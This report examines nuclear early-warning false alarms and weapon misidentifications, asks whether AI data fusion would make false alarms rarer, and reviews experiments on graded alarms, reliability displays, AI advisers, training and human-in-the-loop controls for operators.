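Some invented figures show how the evidence combines, although Petrov did not calculate anything. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, a high figure that implies one attack every 27 years on average. Suppose also that the system would certainly detect an attack but gave a false alarm of this kind one night in 100. The alarm then raises the chance of an attack to about 1%. If so few missiles were ten times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. If a picture showing no launch was also five times more likely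 in a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. Starting with a chance of attack ten times higher, to allow for the tension at the time, would raise the result to only about 1 in 500.

A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the satellite's signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Nothing had broken, so the equipment check, which tested for broken parts, could not find the error.

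### Whether Petrov averted a war

Podvig thinks the usual account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real. Petrov's report contributed to the correct judgement that the alarm was false, but Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised this anyway.

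Podvig's other argument concerns what would have happened if they had believed it. Soviet procedure had several steps:

1. The General Staff's duty officer would set up a call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command". Without it, the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order.
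3. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. Only then would the leaders decide whether to order a launch. They could choose not to respond, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

A false alarm from the satellites could therefore have led to the second step, but not the third, which required explosions that sunlight could not produce. This requirement is strong protection because it does not depend on an officer making the right judgement in a few minutes.

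Podvig's argument about procedure is more convincing than his argument about what senior officers would have thought that night. The officers received Petrov's assessment along with the alarm, so nobody knows how they would have judged the alarm alone. The lack of evidence that they believed the alarm counts for less because hardly any documents are available. The military also took the incident seriously enough to set up a special commission that reported to the defence minister.

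A preliminary command would have removed a physical barrier to launch during a very tense period, making a second error, such as a false report of a nuclear explosion, more dangerous. Petrov's sound decision reduced this risk, but it was probably not the only thing that kept the alarm from leading to war.

### Waiting for proof

The Soviet Union waited for explosions partly because it had no radars far beyond its borders, so it would have had very little time to launch on a warning. Its planners relied instead on enough weapons surviving an attack to strike back. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

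How much evidence a country should require before acting on a warning depends on whether it could still respond after an attack. If it would lose that ability unless it launched at once, missing an attack would be disastrous, and even doubtful warnings become hard to ignore. Waiting is less dangerous for a country that can respond afterwards, so it can demand better evidence, though it would have to absorb the first explosions before responding.

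Wright estimates that a US president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming ones arrived. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that adding the option of launching under attack to American war plans in the late 1970s weakened the safeguard of first confirming that an attack was happening. American submarines could still respond later, so the deadline is short partly because the United States chose to keep its land-based missiles ready for immediate launch.

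If leaders wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack, the first ones may kill them before they can order a response. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this situation. It was a system of command rockets that could transmit launch orders to missile silos. Planners discussed letting it issue the order automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig writes that the idea did not win enough support and that the system never operated this way, so a person would still have had to assess the situation.

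Russia may now rely more on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure is much the same and that Russia may have chosen the wording to keep attackers uncertain, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

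### A research rocket and a mistaken order

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The radar detected it correctly, and the system apparently gave an alert.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from that site, so experience with earlier launches would not have helped them much. Norway later changed its procedure for giving notice.

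The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending the preliminary command, to talk to military leaders. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin was shown the terminal in a demonstration the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, no account suggests that the leaders sent the preliminary command.

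In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically sent a false order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based missiles, telling them to put their units on combat alert. Only one centre, in charge of a single division, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake.

This incident is an unusually good record of many crews facing the same error, but the 97% success rate may not apply in general, because the centres may have consulted one another or the order may have been obviously odd. Even at that rate, if 30 centres decided independently, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would obey. It mattered greatly that the order only raised readiness and did not authorise a launch. The record also cannot show how many of the sceptical centres would have hesitated over a genuine order.

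### A record written by survivors

People have caught every false alarm before it led to war, but survivorship bias makes this very weak evidence that the safeguards are good. If a false alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write the history. People who had avoided such a war would find the same perfect record whether the chance of disaster was one in a million per alarm or one in ten.

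The stages before a launch provide somewhat more evidence about the risk. None of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980 led to a missile attack conference, but four cases are too few to show that the risk of this was low. Even if each had had a 50% chance of leading to one, there would have been about a 6% chance that none did.

The record contains no real attacks, so officers' stated reasons for doubting the warnings are more informative than the fact that they were right. In November 1979 and June 1980, they had direct sensor data that contradicted the alarms.

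Secrecy also affects which cases are known. The faulty chip's first false alarm, which lasted six seconds on 28 May 1980, did not become public until 2012. Published cases may overrepresent false alarms that lasted long enough to cause a military response or a diplomatic complaint.

Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. In criticism that the National Security Archive also summarises, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials were too ready to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape, and too slow to see weaknesses in how they had designed the system. Under worse conditions, such as high political tension or a simultaneous Soviet missile test, the same false alarm might have led to a stronger reaction. Sagan's view fits the evidence better than Brown's, because the officers judged well but also had clear contradictory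 data and, in 1980, nonsensical numbers to help them.

### Whether AI would make false alarms rarer

People who favour using AI in early warning expect it to reduce false alarms through data fusion, the combining of information from many sources into one assessment. The history gives them a good argument, because the information that could have exposed an error often existed but had not reached the people who needed it. Norway had announced its rocket, and the Soviet site commander knew that the Chinese attack was a training exercise. Software that combined sensor readings with launch notices, test schedules, fault reports and the position of the sun might find the innocent explanation in seconds, which would leave leaders more of their few minutes to think.

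Much of this comparison doesn't require AI. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC) told its duty officer to compare two sets of data. AI would be more useful where the signals are too many or too complicated for a person or a fixed rule to compare, such as faint heat sources seen by several satellites.

Critics point first to the shortage of training data. Satellites have recorded many real missile launches, so a program could learn to recognise one. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so examples of that would have to come from simulations. A program trained on simulated attacks might have been especially likely to mistake the test data of November 1979 for a real one. It would also have few examples of the strange events that cause the worst false alarms. A program trained before 1960, for example, would have had no record of the moon's radar echo, which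 caused a false alarm that year.

Errors might also be harder to explain in a neural network. Investigators could not reproduce the 1979 failure in NORAD's system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in 1981, according to GAO. A neural network learns its own rules from data, so there may be no single faulty instruction to find.

The critics' best argument is that operators would doubt a more reliable system less. Soviet officers knew that their warning systems were unreliable, and Podvig lists this among the things that helped them dismiss false alarms. If a system were wrong only once in ten years, its operators would have little reason to suspect it on the day it failed, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many would follow it. Supporters can reply that keeping a system unreliable is a poor way to keep people alert, since the same doubt could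 make them dismiss a real attack.

AI might make false alarms rarer but each remaining one more dangerous. If it cut serious false alarms from ten in a decade to one, but made officers 20 times as likely to believe each one, the overall danger would double. Nobody has measured either effect for a nuclear warning crew. It would be safer to have AI look for reasons why an alert might be false while officers kept a separate display of the raw sensor data. The AI could still falsely reassure officers during a real attack, but this would do less harm to a country that can wait for proof before responding.

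In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither statement bans AI from analysing warning data. The word "informing" could cover early warning, but an officer who approved an AI assessment without seeing any other evidence might still count as a human in control. In June 1980, when screens falsely showed 2,020 missiles, an officer in that position would not have known that the sensors had detected none.

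## Trials of designs and procedures meant to help operators catch errors

In June 1980, the officers at Strategic Air Command compared an alert with raw sensor data. Most operators cannot do this, so researchers and armed forces have looked for other ways to help them notice wrong alerts. Psychologists and engineers have tested some measures in experiments, including graded alerts, information about an aid's reliability, and alarms sorted by importance. The US Army adopted others after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, such as new training and tighter control over firing, but no published trial compares crews with and without them. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually added time or a greater chance of missing a real threat.

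### Alerts that show how likely a threat is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether the evidence barely reaches the threshold or far exceeds it. A graded alarm has at least two thresholds, so weaker evidence produces a "warning" and stronger evidence produces an "alarm". The operator can then save a full response for the alerts most likely to be true.

In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) compared an ordinary alarm with a graded system in a trial with 60 students. The students kept water flow and temperature steady in a simulated plant while a second screen alerted them to two faults, a broken steam line and a burst steam generator tube. They could ignore an alert, or call up the plant's indicators and decide whether the fault was real. Half the ordinary alarm's alerts were true. The graded system gave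 both alarms, of which 90% were true, and warnings, of which 10% were true.

The researchers scored how well students told true alerts from false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for getting everything right. Students with graded alerts scored 0.92 when choosing which steam line alerts to investigate, and students with ordinary alerts scored 0.47. The design almost guaranteed a large gap, because students with ordinary alerts had no way to tell true from false until they opened the indicators. The conclusions students reached after checking the indicators are a fairer test. For the steam line, they scored 0.97 with graded alerts and 0.92 with ordinary ones. For the burst tube, whose indicators could mislead when the steam line had also broken, they scored 0.76 and 0.66. The grades seem to have helped more where the other evidence was poor.

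The drawback was that students tended to ignore warnings. Given the percentages above, alarms and warnings must have been equally common, so a student who ignored every warning would have missed two of the 20 real faults of each kind. Ragsdale and colleagues also found that students who skipped the check on the first fault had more trouble judging alerts about the second, although the paper's results and discussion sections give different combinations of alarms as the cause.

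Later experiments used the simulated chemical plant in which Manzey and colleagues had studied responses to unreliable alarms. In one, 60 people worked with either an ordinary or a graded system. Both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but the graded system labelled only 16 of these as alarms and the other 52 as warnings. Of the 16 alarms, 14 were true.

| | Ordinary alarm | Graded system: alarm | Graded system: warning |
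|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: people acted on it | About 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Check available: people checked it first | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Check available: people acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |

With the graded system, the cry-wolf effect shifted from the alarms to the warnings, where it did less harm. When people could not check the alerts, those with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups made few mistakes, but people with the graded system spent less time checking and so got more of their other work done.

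More grades of alert may not be better. A later experiment in the same plant gave each of 59 people one of four systems and no way to check the alerts. Of those given a graded system with three kinds of alert, most ignored the lowest and half treated the middle one like a full alarm, in effect turning it back into an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. People did best with an ordinary high-threshold alarm. Judging by its settings, it must have missed about eight faults in 30, compared with about one for a low-threshold alarm. But people using it missed fewer faults overall because they answered every alert, while those with the low-threshold alarm ignored many true ones.

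This is a good argument for fewer, better alerts in a factory, but a weaker one in missile defence, where an undetected missile may kill people and a frightened crew is less likely to ignore an alert. Grades also help only if the system is right more often when it is more confident. Patriot's software judged the Tornado by features such as its speed and angle of descent. A grade based on those features might have shown the crew a high probability that the aircraft was a missile.

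### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Soldiers on foot can carry a form of IFF. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal towards the person in its sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply does not prove that someone is an enemy. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian experiments in which Wang, Neyedli and colleagues studied how people used simulated versions of this aid.

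The researchers calculated how readily a person should fire, given how often the aid was right, how common enemies were and how serious each type of error was. They compared this with how readily participants actually fired to see whether they relied on the aid too much or too little. Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability from experience. Telling them the true figure brought their trust and reliance closer to the level it justified.

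Another experiment tested how to display that figure. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its answer instead of showing them separately. Meyer had found that people struggle to ignore a worthless warning when the display merges it with the data. Merging may be useful when it makes the aid's unreliability as hard to overlook as its answer.

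Bryant gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how many mistaken shots the displays prevented. The reliability figure is also hard to interpret, because the probability that someone who does not reply is an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies nearby. If one friendly transponder in ten fails and enemies never reply, about 91% of people who do not reply are enemies when the two groups are equal in number. With 20 friends for every enemy, only a third are. A reliability figure from a test range could therefore badly mislead soldiers who are mostly among friends.

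Knowing about a flaw in an aid does not always help operators. In another infantry simulation, participants did better with either a rifle-mounted aid or a tracking system that displayed the positions of friendly soldiers. When the displayed positions were ten seconds old, the tracking system lost much of its benefit, whether or not participants knew about the delay. People who know that an aid is often wrong can demand more evidence before firing, but they cannot work out where a soldier is now just from knowing that the displayed position is ten seconds old.

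A general warning to be alert is a poor substitute for specific information. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was hostile. When their briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies, but they were not significantly better at recognising real ones and mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies slightly more often. The crew of the Vincennes had received a similar warning before the Fourth of July weekend.

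### Sorting the alarms and adding an AI adviser

When one fault sets off dozens of alarms, operators can miss the important one. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared several remedies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were divided into four groups. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures, and the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI adviser that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

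Each participant faced three faults. In the hardest, the cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers then built a Bayesian network and a logistic regression model to estimate each group's chance of success.

| Support | Medium fault (Bayesian network) | Hardest fault (Bayesian network) | Hardest fault (logistic regression) |
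|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 91% | 31% | 45% |

In the Bayesian network, operators with prioritised alarms and paper did better on the hardest fault than those with the AI adviser, by 52% to 31%. The logistic regression reverses the order, but it is weak evidence for the AI because it represents the type of support as a single number. This forces the estimated effect to rise or fall steadily from the first group to the fourth, which would tend to hide a peak at the second.

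The direct comparisons between groups support only more cautious conclusions. On the hardest fault, operators with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than those with unsorted ones. Even this result is tentative, because Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Neither moving the procedures to the screen nor adding the AI made a significant difference to errors. The researchers did not directly compare the AI group with the group that had prioritised alarms and paper procedures.

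With the AI adviser, operators reacted sooner to the easier faults and brought the plant back to normal faster. The benefit shrank in confusing situations, when operators most need help. The scenarios included plant failures but no bad advice, so they cannot show whether operators would have noticed a wrong diagnosis or found it more convincing because it came with consequences and steps.

Prioritising alarms requires designers to decide in advance which ones matter, and an unusual fault may first appear in an alarm they ranked low. In the hardest scenario, operators with prioritised alarms kept the reactor safe more often than those with unsorted alarms, but they set the cooling less accurately.

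### Answering first, and reminders to check

People who see a machine's advice first may look only for evidence that fits it. One remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn, and the West Point team all used this order, and participants still sometimes changed their judgement to match wrong advice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how many errors the order prevented.

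Having people answer before they see the computer's answer guarantees that they look at the target, but this would be hard for a Patriot crew. The display would have to hide the computer's classification while the crew judged the track from its speed, height and path, and there may be no time for this. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but even a five-second delay would matter if the crew had less than ten seconds.

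Dividing the work might be more practical. One person could follow the flight schedule and the radio without seeing the computer's label, then tell the crew which friendly aircraft should be in the area. This would require an extra member of staff rather than extra seconds. That person would also judge more independently than Skitka's co-pilots, who saw the same message as their partners.

Reminders are easier to add, but the word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a reminder that is always there. A stricter design would not proceed until the operator had entered a reading from another instrument. On the Vincennes, a rule requiring the crew to read out two successive altitudes before reporting a descent might have exposed the mistake. Skitka did not test a compulsory check like this, which would also delay the response to every real attack.

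### Training crews to expect mistakes

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley argued that Patriot crews needed deeper expertise. Automation handles the routine cases and leaves people with the unusual ones, which they can judge only if they understand how the system classifies a track. Drills do not teach this, so Hawley recommended that crews work repeatedly through difficult cases with expert coaching, a method known as deliberate practice. The Defense Science Board also called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

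Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a demonstration of this training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The demonstration used new lessons, separate training equipment and experienced operators as instructors. Hawley reports positive results but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. The Army then let units acquire more of the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

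The Army changed some of its training so that crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

An earlier test of upgraded Patriot software had produced friendly-fire errors like those of the war. This is weak evidence against training, because the crews had completed the scheduled sessions without reaching the required standard. Hawley had warned that poorly prepared crews would make the results hard to interpret. Nobody could tell whether the new software and procedures had failed or the crews had never learned to use them.

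The best-controlled evidence shows a much smaller benefit. Skitka's lesson on automation bias required few resources and reduced errors, but students who took it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

According to Armed Forces Journal, operators need several years of full-time work to become competent at a system like Patriot, and the Army's personnel rules usually move them to another job before then. Longer postings would be expensive and could slow soldiers' careers, but new equipment cannot replace the experience they provide.

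Epping and colleagues found that the mix of cases people see affects how much evidence they require, so a crew that practised mostly on false tracks could hesitate over a real missile. Exercises therefore need real threats too, either in the proportions expected in war or with instructors explaining the difference afterwards. Exercises also cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of, and in 1960 these would not have included radar echoes from the moon, which caused a false alarm at Thule that year.

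### Who has to agree before a missile leaves

Patriot crews first tried to prevent automatic launches by putting their launchers on standby, but this failed when an officer ordered the launchers back to ready. The Army replaced this precaution with a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing at a track until an operator explicitly consents. The earlier failure occurred because an order to make launchers ready could mean either preparation or permission to fire, and requiring consent to engage a particular track removes that ambiguity.

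Weapon Safe would have done less to protect the Tornado, because it prevents launches that nobody intended. A crew that believes the missile symbol will consent to the shot, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person did confirm an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Preventing a launch that the crew wants requires better evidence or a different decision-maker.

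The extra step also takes time, which matters most in a mass attack. An operator who needs ten seconds for each decision would take two minutes to deal with 12 incoming missiles. Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against many ballistic missiles at once. The Army's later practice of using manual mode against aircraft and automatic mode against ballistic missiles follows this reasoning.

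After the second shootdown, the Air Force went much further and took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific permission from the Air Force controller. A controller who can see the whole air operation is a better check than a second person in the same van, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched no more interceptors and shot down no more friendly aircraft, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at them.

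If the rule had applied from the start of the war, it would probably have saved two aircraft and three lives. It might also have let through some of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged. Whether it would have done more good than harm depends on where those missiles would have landed and what they carried. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

Return corridors, the agreed routes used in procedural identification, are a less demanding precaution, because they work even if a transponder has failed, and nobody has to make a call. But an enemy may learn the route, and a damaged aircraft may not be able to follow it. The crew identifying aircraft also has to know how pilots actually fly the route, or an aircraft away from the centre line may look suspicious, as Flight 655 did.

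The Army also tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. According to Hawley, the air defence branch had come to accept that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. A larger team can divide the work and draw on more sources, but its members need time to exchange information. They can also make the same mistake together, as the crew in the crowded combat information centre on the Vincennes did.

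### Patriot and Aegis

Because Patriot and Aegis offer almost the same modes, Kahn and colleagues use them to compare how two organisations manage similar machines.

| | Patriot, up to 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in Army guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Mainly the computer, with a small crew | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
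| Emphasis in training | Speed, drills and trust in the system | The crew's own responsibility, and the possibility of equipment failure |
| Well-known failure | Crews accepted missile tracks that were false | The Vincennes crew believed in a descent that their consoles contradicted |

The Navy's written guidance was not consistently cautious, although its approach sounds safer. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Crews were thus told to disregard the possibility of faulty equipment when they had no other way to check. Although this would have suited a ship facing a real missile, it would have been disastrous for a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

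The comparison cannot show which service had the better rules, because nobody has published how many false tracks each system produced or how many its crews caught. The settings also differ, since a ship is often the target itself and a few seconds' hesitation may kill hundreds of sailors. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. Their conclusion is supported by what happened a month after they published, in 2024, when the Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18.

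The Patriot and Vincennes records suggest different remedies. Patriot crews needed reasons and opportunities to doubt a classification, while the Vincennes crew needed a way to make one another look at the data. A rule that only gave people more control would have helped the Patriot crews but not the Vincennes crew.

### What a human in the loop has to be able to do

Rules for automated weapons often require a human "in the loop", who must approve each use of force, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. According to Hawley, American air and missile defences had worked for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to the one in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used these systems,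 and officials would say they had met it when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

A consent button gives operators only control over an engagement. The Defense Science Board recommended a "man-in-the-loop" approach for Patriot in which operators would also have awareness of the engagement. Armed Forces Journal adds that crews must have the expertise to understand the information in front of them.

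The operator also needs evidence independent of the machine's, enough time to consult it and the authority to refuse a shot. Commanders have to accept that some refusals will be wrong, because an operator who expects punishment for letting a missile through, but not for trusting the computer, has good reason to approve every shot.

A regulator could test whether crews catch errors instead of checking that an operator is present. Instructors could insert false tracks into exercises without warning and count how many the crew caught in time. The test would need many false tracks, because a crew that misses one in seven on average would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the crew would have to catch about 300 without a miss. The exercises would also have to include tracks that represent real threats, because a crew that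 never fired would catch every false track.
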